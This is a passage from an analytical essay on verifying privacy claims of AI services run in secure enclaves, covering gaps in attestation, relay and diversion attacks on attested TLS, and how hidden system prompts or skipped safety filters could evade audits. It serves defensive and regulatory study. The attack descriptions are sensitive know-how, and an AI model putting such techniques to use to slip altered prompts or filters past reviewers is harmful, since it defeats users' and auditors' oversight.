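Bakos Lang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. A user's request first goes to an enclave called the orchestrator, which passes it to other enclaves that run the models. These enclaves do not check the orchestrator's attestation, though it checks theirs, so an attacker could temporarily replace it with a rogue program and use that program to break into a model's enclave. Once the real orchestrator returned, it would receive the correct launch measurement and send users' messages to the compromised enclave. The reviewers note that the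 model's enclave keeps nothing from earlier requests, which makes the attack harder, but the enclave must still withstand hostile requests.

To limit such attacks, Meta disables remote login, loads applications only at startup, and regularly restarts the machines. A restart removes malicious code that exists only in memory, though the attacker can try again if the bug remains.

Some systems can also add to their measurements after launch. Intel TDX has registers for this, and Hess and colleagues suggested a virtual security chip that could do something similar on AMD. These would record a new file that the software loads normally, but not an attacker's direct corruption of memory, because no measured program would report it.

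### What a model's hash does not cover

The same weights can give different answers depending on how the software uses them. Suppose a company publishes the hash of its model at 16 bits per weight, but its server quantizes the weights to 4 bits while loading them. The file's hash matches the published one, but the GPU computes with different numbers. A verifier who knew only that hash could not tell whether an audit of the original model still applied. The enclave could also hash the quantized weights, as in *Attestable Audits*, or the measurement could include the exact conversion.

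A file of weights can also contain program code. When Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing, the system loaded models in a format that allows code to run when the file is opened. The hash covered any such code too, but only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement could see the files, and they might not notice a program hidden among billions of weights. Meta has since moved to a format that doesn't run code.

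Most chatbots also receive a system prompt, instructions that the company places before the user's text. Meta keeps its prompts private but puts their hash in the transparency log. Hess and colleagues found that this hash left out the file names. The software hashed the contents of each file, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the result.

An example shows why the names matter. L and S are the genuine prompts for summarizing long and short conversations, and M is an invented prompt that tells the model to leave out any message about a strike.

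| Order in the hash | Contents | File name during review | File name in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | example.json | long.json |
| 2 | L | long.json | short.json |
| 3 | S | short.json | unused.json |

The contents are in the same order both times, so both folders have the same hash:

H(H(M) ‖ H(L) ‖ H(S))

During the review, the software never opens example.json, so the reviewers may well ignore it. In service, the software opens long.json and gives M to the model. The hashes of the model and the prompts haven't changed, but summaries of long conversations no longer mention the strike.

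Bakos Lang and colleagues judged that outsiders could detect an attempt by Meta to make the summarizer misbehave, because the attestation covers the programs and the log covers the weights. Renaming the prompts would change neither. A simple fix is to pack the folder into a single archive that includes the file names, then hash the archive. Meta had not done this when the audit ended. It replied that nobody could use private files to run unmeasured code, and that its internal controls made the attack less feasible. The first point does not address the flaw, since plain text is enough to change the summaries. The audit's opening summary lists the flaw as resolved, but the detailed entry and the final count treat it as open.

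A safety filter often gives each answer a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the filter no longer blocks an answer that scores 0.7, even though the hashes of the model and the filter have not changed. Meta's log now has separate categories for such thresholds, the database behind its checks, and a list of trending topics.

Companies also use feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off without a new release, sometimes for only some users. The measurement covers the code for both settings of each flag. If it does not cover which setting is in use, a program with 20 independent flags has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible configurations with the same measurement, and an auditor would normally test only a few of them.

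External tools cannot be fully measured in advance. Some features of Private Processing let the model search the web, with up to five queries per prompt of at most 100 characters each. The queries leave the enclave unencrypted and go to Meta's other servers, then to a search company. The measurement covers the program that sends the queries but not the results, so the same question may get a different answer after a website changes. WhatsApp shows users the exact queries and the sources, so they can at least see what influenced the answer.

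### A shared list and tests that should fail

Meta's log has 12 categories, from the operating system to the filter thresholds. Another company could draw up a shorter list and advertise the same kind of attestation. With a shared list for AI services, a regulator could see what each company had left out. The list would need to include at least:

- the weights in the form that the GPU uses, and the software that runs them
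- the system prompts, with their file names
- the safety filters, with their thresholds
- feature flags, and settings such as how much randomness the model uses
- the tools that the model may call

For settings that change too often to measure, the list could specify which values the software may accept. Bakos Lang and colleagues set a higher standard for full transparency, with attestation covering every file and all code open source. The network settings show how hard this standard is to meet, even for a company that is trying.

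A list is useful only if the software enforces it. Programmers mostly test that a system works with the right inputs, while negative tests check that it refuses wrong ones. Trail of Bits thinks such tests could have caught many of the flaws it found.

In one negative test, the auditors altered a private file so that it no longer matched its log entry. The checking program detected the mismatch, printed an error and stopped. The main service started anyway. The source code contained an instruction that should have prevented this, but the tool that built the virtual machine ignored it. Someone who only read the source could easily have concluded that the check worked. Meta fixed the problem before launch.

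The list would also make these tests easier to plan. For each of Meta's 12 categories, a tester could try an altered file, an expired one, a revoked one and one from the wrong category. A computer could run all 48 tests before every release.

But these tests would not have revealed the unmeasured hardware tables, because nobody had put them on a list. To find such gaps, testers can vary everything the host sends to the virtual machine and look for changes in behaviour that leave the attestation the same. Trail of Bits did some of this by sending many automatically generated inputs through the channels between the host and the virtual machine. This work needs to be repeated because Meta updates the operating system image about once a week and has added features since the audits. The service the two firms examined in 2025 summarized messages and could not search the web.

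## Linking attestation to a connection and agreeing on standards

Even a complete measurement describes only the machine that signed it. The fourth premise is that the user is currently connected to that machine. This premise can be false even when the attestation and the encrypted connection are both valid.

Most encrypted internet connections use TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. Its current version, TLS 1.3, starts with a handshake. The user's device picks a secret number x and sends the public value gˣ. The server picks y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute the shared secret gˣʸ and derive their encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper who saw only the public values can't compute that secret. Nothing in this exchange proves who picked y, so the server also sends a certificate for its web address and signs the handshake with the private key that matches the certificate.

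The TLS certificate shows that whoever answered has the right key, and the attestation shows that an enclave somewhere runs the published software. If nothing ties the two together, they can concern different machines, even without an attacker. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes services in which a gateway ends the TLS connection, decrypts the traffic and passes it to the servers behind it. Unless the user's device adds a second layer of encryption, the gateway can read every prompt, however good the enclave's attestation is.

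A dishonest AI provider could exploit the gap by keeping one genuine enclave to answer challenges while running the conversations on ordinary servers. An attested connection, which is cryptographically tied to an attestation, is supposed to prevent this.

### Replay, relay and diversion

For example, a law firm sends contracts to an AI service for review. The service promises to run its published software in enclaves at a guarded data centre in Munich, and the firm's computer requires an attestation before it sends anything.

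In a replay, the attacker presents an old report. For example, the operator runs the published software on Monday and saves the attestation report. On Tuesday, the operator switches to a version that keeps copies, but shows the firm Monday's report. The firm's computer can prevent this by sending a fresh nonce that the report must include.

In a relay, the report is fresh but comes from another machine. The firm's computer connects to a fake server and sends it a nonce. The fake server forwards the nonce to the genuine enclave and returns the enclave's report to the firm. The firm then sends its contracts encrypted with a key the fake server holds, so the fake server can read them. Gu and colleagues point out that the attacker can pass the contracts to the real service and return its answer, so the firm gets the review it expected and has no reason to be suspicious.

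In a diversion, the connection ends at an enclave with the right software, but on the wrong machine. Someone who controls part of the network redirects the firm's connection from Munich to a server in a rented flat. They have already extracted the server's keys with an interposer. The measurement is still correct because it doesn't include location. According to the IETF's draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs to control the network and have the attestation key of any one machine in the world.

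### What the formal analysis found

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led two studies of attested TLS, one on diversion and one on relays. Both used ProVerif, a program that checks a description of a protocol for ways an attacker could violate a security goal by intercepting, altering or forwarding messages. The researchers decide which keys the attacker starts with.

The diversion study, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), modelled two protocols. In Intel's RA-TLS, the server prepares its evidence before the handshake. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, the server produces it during the handshake. Both protocols send the evidence in place of the usual certificate, so the user's device never checks the server's long-term identity.

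According to slides by Sardar (2025), neither protocol let an attacker alter the evidence, but only the IETF draft guaranteed that it was fresh. Both let an attacker divert a connection to any server that ran the same software in an enclave, so one compromised enclave could endanger every connection of this kind.

The relay study started from a version of the protocol with the diversion problem already fixed. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, asked what an enclave should put in the free field of its report to tie it to one connection. In simplified form, the goal was

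client accepts evidence e on a connection with key k, and server issues e on a connection with key k′ ⇒ k = k′

They tested the goal at three levels. At the weakest level, k is the shared secret gˣʸ. At the middle level, it is a key that encrypts part of the handshake, and at the strongest, it is the key that encrypts the user's data. A protocol that meets the goal at the strongest level also meets it at the other two.

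*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests seven values for the free field and reports that all seven failed. The values were the random number that the device sends in every TLS handshake, a separate nonce for the attestation, the server's public key, a value computed from the device's first message (the early exporter), and three combinations of these. None of the products reached even the weakest level, as Cocos AI, one of the affected vendors, acknowledges in *TLS and TEEs*.

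Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium all combined the attestation nonce with the server's public key. The IETF draft added the early exporter to this combination. Meta's Private Processing at first used only the random number from the TLS handshake, but its updated specification uses the same combination as Cocos AI. By September 2026, the prototype had been archived, the IETF draft had been withdrawn, and another vendor, Privasys, had moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues considered Contrast and Meta's system still vulnerable.

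They count 14 published security advisories and database entries, but these describe fewer than 14 flaws. Three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases, and five cover one flaw in five pieces of Privasys code. Another concerns swapped software images, which affect what the enclave loads rather than the connection. Some of the other flaws were simple programming errors. For example, one version of Cocos AI accepted AMD reports whose free field was empty, which left nothing to compare with the connection.

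### Can a sound design stop relays?

The press and some engineers seem to disagree about the result. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that none of the seven methods prevented relay attacks. *TEE Anchor* argues that robust designs, which tie the attestation report to something like the server's certificate, prevent these attacks unless a private key leaks.

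Both statements are correct, because the relay study gave the attacker the private key that the server uses in the handshake. The attack in the official description of the Cocos AI flaw, reproduced in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, also requires extracting this key. If the report contains only a nonce, an attacker can forward the nonce without stealing a key. Including the server's public key in the report means the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign the handshake with the user.

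This reassurance depends on how well the server protects the key. *TEE Anchor* assumes that only a physical attack could extract it, which seems too optimistic because it leaves out software bugs. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) points to Heartbleed, a bug in widely used TLS software that leaked servers' private keys. Keys can also be weak from the start. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that made recent AMD processors sometimes return poor random numbers while reporting success, though they don't show that it affected any attested connection.

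If the company under inspection creates the key outside the enclave and then loads it, the company has a copy without needing to steal one. The regulator should therefore require the measured software to generate the key inside the enclave and never release it.

Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The relay flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 and Fabricked 5.9. But TEE.fail, which let researchers forge Intel attestations, has no score in their table, so the ranking is a poor guide to which attacks matter most. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing, argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is fair, and it means better protocols can fix the problem.

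### Repairs during and after the handshake

Weinhold and colleagues published one such protocol, TLS+RA, in 2025. The enclave's report contains a hash of the handshake messages, including a nonce, together with the shared secret:

H(handshake messages ‖ gˣʸ)

A relay attacker must run two handshakes, one with the user and one with the enclave. These produce different shared secrets, so the enclave's report does not match the user's connection. Stealing the server's certificate key does not help, because that key does not reveal gˣʸ. This method was not among the seven in the relay study.

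Even this design cannot tie the report to the key that encrypts the user's data. That key depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, including the one that carries the report, so the report would have to contain a value that could be computed only after the report existed. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) therefore concludes that attestation during the handshake can reach the middle level at most.

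Attestation after the handshake avoids the circularity. The device and the server first set up an ordinary TLS connection. The device then requests evidence through that connection, and the enclave returns a report tied to a value that both sides derive from the connection's keys. The device sends no prompt until it has checked the report. It can request new evidence later on the same connection, which is useful for sessions that stay open for hours. This method requires changes to the programs that use TLS, but not to TLS itself.

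Sardar lists no known attacks on this approach, but this is limited evidence that it is secure, because the formal analysis was still under way in 2026 and he co-authored the IETF draft that proposes it.

TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, adds attestation without changing the application or its TLS software. A program inside the confidential virtual machine watches for the public value gʸ that the server sends in each handshake, and requests a report containing a hash of it. On the user's device, a gate lets the first handshake message through but holds back everything after it. If the hash in the report matches the gʸ that the device received, the gate opens and stays open for the rest of the connection.

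Sardar and colleagues argue that a report must include a shared secret to stop relay attacks, whereas TLSLatch uses only a public value, gʸ. Gu and colleagues respond with a written proof that an attacker who substitutes her own value for gʸ can't get a matching report, and one who forwards the real gʸ can't compute the encryption keys. The proof assumes that the watching program never attests to a value from outside the machine and that y never leaks. A reviewer would have to inspect the code to check these assumptions.

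TLSLatch adds little delay. On three types of client computer, it added 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds to a one-kilobyte request. It increased the transfer time for 64 megabytes by 4.6% on Linux, 1.7% on Windows and 0.4% on macOS. The test server used a processor from the Chinese maker Hygon, so the figures may differ on Intel or AMD machines.

The number of new connections per second falls much more. Handling 64 requests at a time, the server completed 271 requests per second with TLSLatch, compared with roughly 3,100 with ordinary TLS. The bottleneck is the chip, which takes about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report, so it can produce at most about 300 per second. This limit would rarely matter for a chatbot, because a user can send many prompts over one connection and a long answer takes seconds to generate.

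A batch mode restores the rate to 94% of normal by covering many connections with one report. But the prompts go out before the confirmation arrives, and the oldest connection in each batch waits more than four seconds for it on average. Batching may be good enough for an auditor who wants a record, but not for a user who wants to keep her prompt secret.

None of these repairs prevents diversion on its own. Gu and colleagues show that, in their own design, an attacker who has the service's certificate key and controls one accepted enclave can still read the prompts. The user's device also has to check which machine it has reached, for example with the certificates for chip numbers that *TEE Anchor* proposes.

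### Common roles and formats

The IETF's RATS architecture (RFC 9334) divides attestation among three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the verdict. In Private Cloud Compute, the user's phone is both verifier and relying party. A school without the expertise to judge evidence could leave verification to a regulator or a specialist company, but it would then have to trust that verifier as well.

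Besides the evidence, the verifier needs reference values and endorsements. Reference values are the measurements it should accept, usually supplied by the software's publisher. Endorsements are statements from others about the attester, such as the chip maker's certificate. The verifier's conclusion is called an attestation result.

The attestation result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets the result from the verifier and shows it to each user. In the background-check model, the user forwards the server's evidence to the verifier. The passport model saves work, but the result can go out of date or be obtained by someone else, so it needs an expiry date and must be bound to the connection.

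Several formats support these exchanges. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) carries signed claims about a device. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* describes a common wrapper that lets different protocols carry evidence, results, endorsements and reference values. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which was still a draft in the IETF listing of March 2026, is a format for endorsements and reference values.

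These formats don't specify how to tie the evidence to a connection. A newer IETF group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), is responsible for that. According to the Internet Society's *New Working Groups*, the IETF set it up on 9 October 2025. An early draft of its charter called for fresh evidence on every connection and for formal analysis while the specification is being written. Sardar says it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter.

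SEAT had not adopted a protocol by late September 2026. Its only adopted document, listed in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, describes security goals and use cases. The goals in an earlier version included protection against relays, attestation that supplements the ordinary check of the server's identity rather than replacing it, and a tie to a machine identifier so that attackers can't divert connections.

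Two competing protocol drafts were still proposals from their authors. One performs attestation during the handshake and optionally again afterwards, while the other performs it only afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the first draft still includes no shared secret in its report. Its authors published a new version on 20 September, after that criticism. In July, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposed common terms for matching the RATS roles to the two ends of a connection.

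### What the formats leave open

An AI service usually needs evidence from both a processor and a GPU. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* describes a test of the two together on Google Cloud, using Intel's attestation service for the Intel processors and NVIDIA's for the H100 GPUs. Putting two valid reports in the same file would not show that they come from the same computer, and the TEE.fail researchers exploited this gap.

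A standard would have to specify how the two reports refer to each other. For example, the confidential virtual machine could challenge the GPU with a hash of its own public key and the user's nonce, then include a hash of the GPU's reply in its own report. The GPU would also have to tie its reply to the encrypted link between the two chips. Otherwise an attacker could forward the challenge to a GPU elsewhere, another relay attack but inside the data centre. A standard format would not protect against someone who had stolen the processor's attestation key and could forge its half of the evidence.

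Reports from different vendors are also hard to compare. *TEE Anchor* found that AMD puts the unique chip number in the report itself, Intel puts it in a certificate that accompanies the report, and Arm puts it in a part of the report called the platform token. It also used different tools to check different vendors' reports. These differences are mostly inconveniences that a common format could remove.

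Differences in what the measurements mean are harder to remove. Intel TDX can add to its measurements after launch but AMD's chips can't, so "the measurement" covers different things on each. The same software also produces different hashes on the two. To check whether an Intel server and an AMD server run the same chatbot, a verifier needs reference values for both and someone to vouch that those values describe the same release.

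A chip can measure a file, but it can't determine whether a model has been audited or a safety filter is active. These claims about the AI have to come from the measured software, and each company can currently define them differently. For example, "model identity" might mean the hash of the weights at one company and a product name that stays the same through several updates at another.

### Fields for an AI attestation

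A common format could reuse the RATS roles and add fields for AI services. The following sketch draws on the failures described so far:

| Field | Contents | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | The verifier's nonce | Processor's signature |
| Connection | A value derived from the connection's keys | Measured software |
| Hardware | Linked processor and GPU reports, with firmware versions | Chip makers |
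| Machine | Chip number, and the date of the last inspection | Whoever guards or inspects the machine |
| Software | Measurement and its entry in the transparency log | Processor and software publisher |
| Model | Hash of the weights as the GPU uses them | Measured software |
| Settings | Hash of system prompts, tools and feature flags | Measured software |
| Safeguards | Each filter's hash and threshold, and whether it ran on this answer | Measured software |
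| Audit | Test, score, date, and hashes of the model and settings tested | Auditor |
| Gaps | Anything that can change an answer but is not in the report | Provider |

The last column matters because a single signature over the whole report would make every claim look equally reliable. For example, the processor's signature on an audit score shows only that the software included the score in the report, and the audit itself may still have been poor.

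The safeguards field has to distinguish between a filter that was loaded and one that checked a particular answer, because a program can load a filter and then skip it for some users. The measured software would therefore have to record the filter's use with each answer, and reviewers would have to check that the software can't record a check that never happened.

An audit should count only if the hashes of both the model and the settings still match those recorded in the audit. Suppose a company gives its model a web search tool a week after the audit. The weights have not changed, but the settings have, and the auditors never tested what the model does with search results. Applied strictly, this rule would also cancel the audit after someone fixed a spelling mistake in the system prompt. The regulator would have to decide in advance which changes need a new test, and record any exceptions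 in the log.

Hashes let a company keep its weights and prompts private, but they do not hide short values. If the format contained only the hash of a filter's threshold, anyone could hash the 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched. Companies may as well publish such settings.

### Standardise now or wait?

Delaying a standard causes problems because companies are already shipping their own designs. Sardar found that Cocos AI sent the attestation nonce in a TLS field meant for the server's name. Contrast did the same before moving it to a field meant for protocol names. Reviewers have to study each design separately. Even Trail of Bits, which audited Private Processing at length but without formal methods, missed the relay attack. With a shared protocol, a proof or a discovered flaw would apply to everyone who used it.

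The withdrawn IETF draft shows the risk of standardizing too early. Weinhold and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the draft, explain that it tied attestation to the server's TLS key to be compatible with a related proposed standard. That choice weakened the protection. If the IETF had approved the draft, phones and servers might have supported it for years, and an attacker might have been able to make newer devices fall back to the old version. Because it was still a draft, its authors could withdraw it.

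Work on a standard list of roles and fields can start early, since adding a field later is fairly easy and a verifier can treat a missing one as unproven. The standard for linking attestation to a connection should wait for a machine-checked proof, ideally by people who did not design the protocol, and verifiers should be able to refuse outdated versions. SEAT is following roughly this order by agreeing on its goals before choosing a protocol.

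A regulator who needs a rule before SEAT finishes could require the result without naming a protocol. The rule might require the evidence to match the key that encrypts the user's data, the user's device to check the evidence before sending a prompt, and the company to publish a formal analysis that assumes the attacker has stolen the server's TLS key.

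## Whether outsiders can inspect the attested software

A phone that completes every check described so far has confirmed only that two hashes match, so its owner still doesn't know what the hashed software does. The fifth premise is that outsiders can obtain that software and understand it. Companies that run AI in enclaves differ widely in how much they let outsiders see.

### Hash, binary, source and rebuild

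Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs, and the enclave measures the binary. A company can publish the binary's hash alone, the binary itself, the source code, or source code that anyone can rebuild into the identical binary.

If the tutoring service that promises to delete pupils' essays publishes only a hash of its software, an inspector can't tell what happens to the essays. The hash commits the service to a particular file, and she can count the releases and see when each one appeared. If a court later orders the company to hand over the software, the hash will show whether it handed over the right file.

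If the service publishes the binary, she can hash it herself and study exactly what the servers run. She can run it on her own computer, give it an essay and watch for attempts to save or send a copy. But a test covers only the inputs she tries, and the program might copy essays only from one school. To rule that out, she has to reverse-engineer the binary, which means working out its logic from the machine instructions. Companies often make this harder by removing the symbols, the names programmers gave to each function.

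Source code is much easier to read, but it is harder to link to what the servers run. The company may have compiled the published code or a version with one extra line. An inspector could compile the source and compare its hash with the attested one, but the hashes would probably differ even if the company is honest. Build tools often write the date or a folder name into the binary, and a different compiler version produces different instructions. The inspector can't tell from the hashes alone whether a difference is harmless or malicious.

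A reproducible build removes the harmless differences. The company fixes the version of every tool and library, replaces the date with a constant, and publishes the recipe. In simplified form, the inspector can then check that

H(build(source, tools)) = attested measurement

If the two match, her conclusions from the source also apply to the servers. She still has to trust the build tools, because a compiler with a hidden backdoor would give everyone the same bad binary. One independent person who gets a different result can warn the rest, so not every user has to repeat the check.

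A binary alone is often better evidence than source code alone if someone has the skill to analyse it, because the binary is what the servers run.

### What the companies publish

| Service | Hashes | Binaries | Source code | Can outsiders rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Public log | Public, up to 90 days later | Some components | No |
| The same service on Google Cloud | Same rules promised | Promised | Host software, according to Google | Unclear |
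| Meta's Private Processing | Log kept by Cloudflare | For eligible researchers | Shown to two auditors | Not fully, as of December 2025 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Public ledger | None as of June 2026 | One library public, some code shown to an auditor | No |
| Solstone's confidential processing | The company's own signed records | Boot file | Public build recipe | Perhaps, but no outsider has tried |

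Apple gives outsiders the most to inspect. According to a copy of its 2024 commitments on the ComputerBase forum, it committed to publishing the operating system, applications and all other executables of every production release. Apple also provides a Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can start, change and debug a release and send prompts to demonstration models. Apple releases source code for selected components under a limited-use licence, such as the code that creates and checks attestations and the program that filters what a server may log.

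Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs an attacker's code with any privileges they choose, up to $250,000 for remote access to users' requests outside the protected system, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position in the network. As of August 2026, according to ConductAtlas's stored copy of the security guide's contents, Apple still offered source code only for "certain security-critical" components.

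For the extension to Google Cloud, Apple promised to publish all binaries and research tools, offer access to live servers in a research mode, and release an updated security guide later in 2026. Its transparency promise also covers the host's firmware and operating system, although the enclave is supposed to protect data from the host. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla report that Apple and Google built open-source host software so that outsiders could inspect it. In July, InfoQ (2026) still listed the guide and the research documents as planned, and it is unclear whether Apple had released them by early December. Apple also said it would phase in the service's full protections during a summer preview, so some early users may have relied on the service before outsiders could inspect it.

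Meta promises to give "eligible researchers" its binaries, its revocation lists and the identities of its authorised servers. It keeps its models and system prompts private, but says these files contain no code. The white paper sets no separate publication rules for Incognito Chat, the private mode of Meta's chatbot. Anyone who wants to inspect that feature would first have to find out which binaries it uses and whether Meta releases them.

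Google committed in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) to publishing the hash of each application binary before the software handles any traffic. It also planned to let experts inspect attestation evidence, make more code and binaries available, and extend its bug bounty to the service. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing the system for Google (NCC Group, 2025). They did not examine the AMD-based confidential computing platform or the phone apps, although the app's check decides which server receives a user's data. Google compares its internal servers' attestations with its own internal reference values.

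In June 2026, *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open alternative, said Google's privacy claims were difficult to verify because the code was closed and there was no binary to inspect. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since published an updated technical brief, audit results and a public record of its server software. A record of the software is less useful than the software itself. Inspection may also become harder, because Google plans to store users' data on its servers so that an assistant can remember them across devices. A reviewer can check fairly easily that a program saves nothing, but it is harder to check that it saves only what it should and lets only the right person read it.

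The smallest company in the table, sol pbc, runs a model for users of its journal app whose computers are too slow to run one. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the build recipe is public and fixes every input by its hash. The measurements that the app accepts are part of its open-source code. In principle, this is more open than Apple's system. However, by November 2026 nobody outside the company had rebuilt the server software or audited the design. The company plans for both only after it has fixed the gaps it knows about.

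### Listed but not yet published

When Apple announced its service, it promised that users' devices would send data only to servers running "publicly listed software" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Software is listed once its hash is in the log. Apple then has up to 90 days to publish the binary, or less if the relevant software updates come out earlier. Until it does, devices can accept a release that no outsider has seen.

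The delay has a reasonable motive. Attackers can compare a new release with the old one to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on devices that haven't been updated. Meta gives a similar reason for holding back files that contain another company's unannounced security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. But Meta replaces the base image of its virtual machines about once a week, and each image expires within weeks. If such fixes kept arriving, about 13 images (90 / 7) could go into service before researchers saw the first, which would already have expired.

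The log can still deter spying during the wait before publication. A company that ran spying software for two months would later have to publish it, publish a file that doesn't match the hash, or leave an entry without a file, and any of these would expose it. A company that expects to last for years has good reason to avoid exposure, but one acting under a secret government order might not be deterred. Exposure would also come only after the users' data had been taken. One remedy is to show each release to a few independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement before phones accept it.

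### Different logs for different people

A public log protects users only if they all see the same one. Engineers call it a split view when a company shows different people different versions of its log. Suppose a company keeps two copies that are identical up to entry 1,000. Entry 1,001 is the normal release in the public copy, but a version that stores every prompt in the other, which the company shows only to one journalist's phone. The phone receives a valid proof that the version that stores prompts is in the log, while researchers who read the public copy find nothing wrong.

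A Merkle tree doesn't prevent this, because each copy is correct on its own. The journalist's phone can check that a new root hash extends an older one, but it only sees roots from her copy. The company does have to keep her on that copy forever. If her phone ever receives a root from the public copy and requests proof that it extends the previous root, the company can't produce that proof.

Independent witnesses make a split view much harder to create. A witness is an organisation that remembers the last root it saw and signs a new root only after checking that it extends the old one. An honest witness will not sign both versions of entry 1,001. The phone accepts a root only if at least k of the n witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting copies therefore need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both.

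With five witnesses:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Four looks like a good compromise. Witnesses don't need to understand the software, and checking a root takes a computer almost no time, so universities or competing companies could easily do it. Witnesses make sure everyone sees the same list, but the list can still include a bad release.

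Cloudflare keeps Meta's log, and phones require Cloudflare's signature on each hash. Meta therefore can't create a private entry by itself, but Cloudflare could sign one and leave it off the public list. According to the white paper, the log is simple and has no Merkle tree, so outsiders have to save copies of the list and compare them to notice a change.

Users can also catch a hidden entry through the numbering. Cloudflare numbers its signatures consecutively, and WhatsApp users can export a report with the number and signature for the software that processed their messages. If a user's report shows number 5,012 and the public list has no entry under that number, or has a different hash, she has signed evidence that something is wrong. These reports are off by default, so a target would have to turn them on before the attack and then show the report to someone who checks it.

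Apple's research tools let anyone verify that the log is consistent. A researcher can therefore tell that nobody has rewritten the log she sees, but not that a particular journalist sees the same one. Jer and extro concede that their company controls every key that signs their public records. They plan to add an outside log but have set no date. Until then, they rely on the fact that changing what the app accepts requires a new release. Users would still have to check that they all got the same release.

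### What researchers found when they looked

In June 2024, before Apple had released anything, Trail of Bits warned that researchers might have to do extensive reverse engineering. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found no symbols in the binaries and no way to reproduce the builds, so they had to reverse-engineer the programs on a Mac and an iPhone to learn whether these followed the published protocol. They knew of no earlier in-depth research on the service except Apple's own, even though the research tools had been public since October 2024. Outside academia, some people had used the tools to run a virtual iPhone.

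Apple calls its anonymous single-use credentials one-time tokens. A device obtains them with a long-lived token, which shows that it may use the service. Dittmar and colleagues altered the tokens stored on their own devices and noted which requests still worked:

- The published source code checks the signature on the long-lived token. The live service accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros.
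- Apple's documentation said the server checks that the one-time token came from the long-lived one. The service accepted a pair from two different Macs.
- Some one-time tokens worked between two and five times.

The researchers did not gain access to anyone's data, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. The unchecked signature might help someone evade anti-abuse measures that Apple has not yet introduced. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

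People who only read the published source would have concluded that the service checks the signature, but it does not. The servers might run different code, or they might run the same code with the check switched off by a setting. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but is inactive. A reproducible build could rule out different code, but it would not reveal a setting outside the measured software.

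Tests of the live service are also limited. Apple offers no public interface for custom prompts, so the researchers had to switch off two of the Mac's main protections to send their own. One long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, and as few as 400 in a row could block it for a month or two, so they collected tokens from several devices to run standard benchmarks. The answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is only weak evidence that Apple keeps nothing, because a server could store a prompt without letting it affect later answers.

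Much of the other inspection comes from firms that the companies hire. Meta's two auditors found dozens of flaws before launch. For Private Cloud Compute, an outside auditor examined the controls over the system that provisions the service (Apple, 2026). This kind of audit assesses how well a company follows its procedures, which is different from reading each release for hidden code.

The amount of software is a problem even for willing reviewers. If every weekly release needed a review as long as NCC Group's review of Google's system, the reviews would take 5,200 person-days a year, or about 24 people working full time. In practice, reviewers would look only at what had changed. They can compare two versions of source code line by line, but comparing binaries is much harder because a small change to the source can shift instructions throughout the file. A bug bounty doesn't pay for this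 routine work, because it rewards only people who find a flaw.

### The dispute over reproducible builds

Critics see the lack of reproducible builds as the largest gap in these systems' transparency. The December 2025 essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds, so researchers could not confirm that the published source matched what the servers ran. It quotes the high-severity finding in Trail of Bits' audit of Meta that changing a single instruction in one binary could be enough to add a backdoor. The essay describes the problem as difficult but solvable and says Meta had made some progress.

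Apple in effect publishes the binaries, so an inspector can examine them without having to trust Apple's build process. This works for inspectors who can find one altered instruction among millions, but few people can do that, and none can do it quickly. Rebuilding the software from source and comparing the result with the published binary would reveal the same change within hours.

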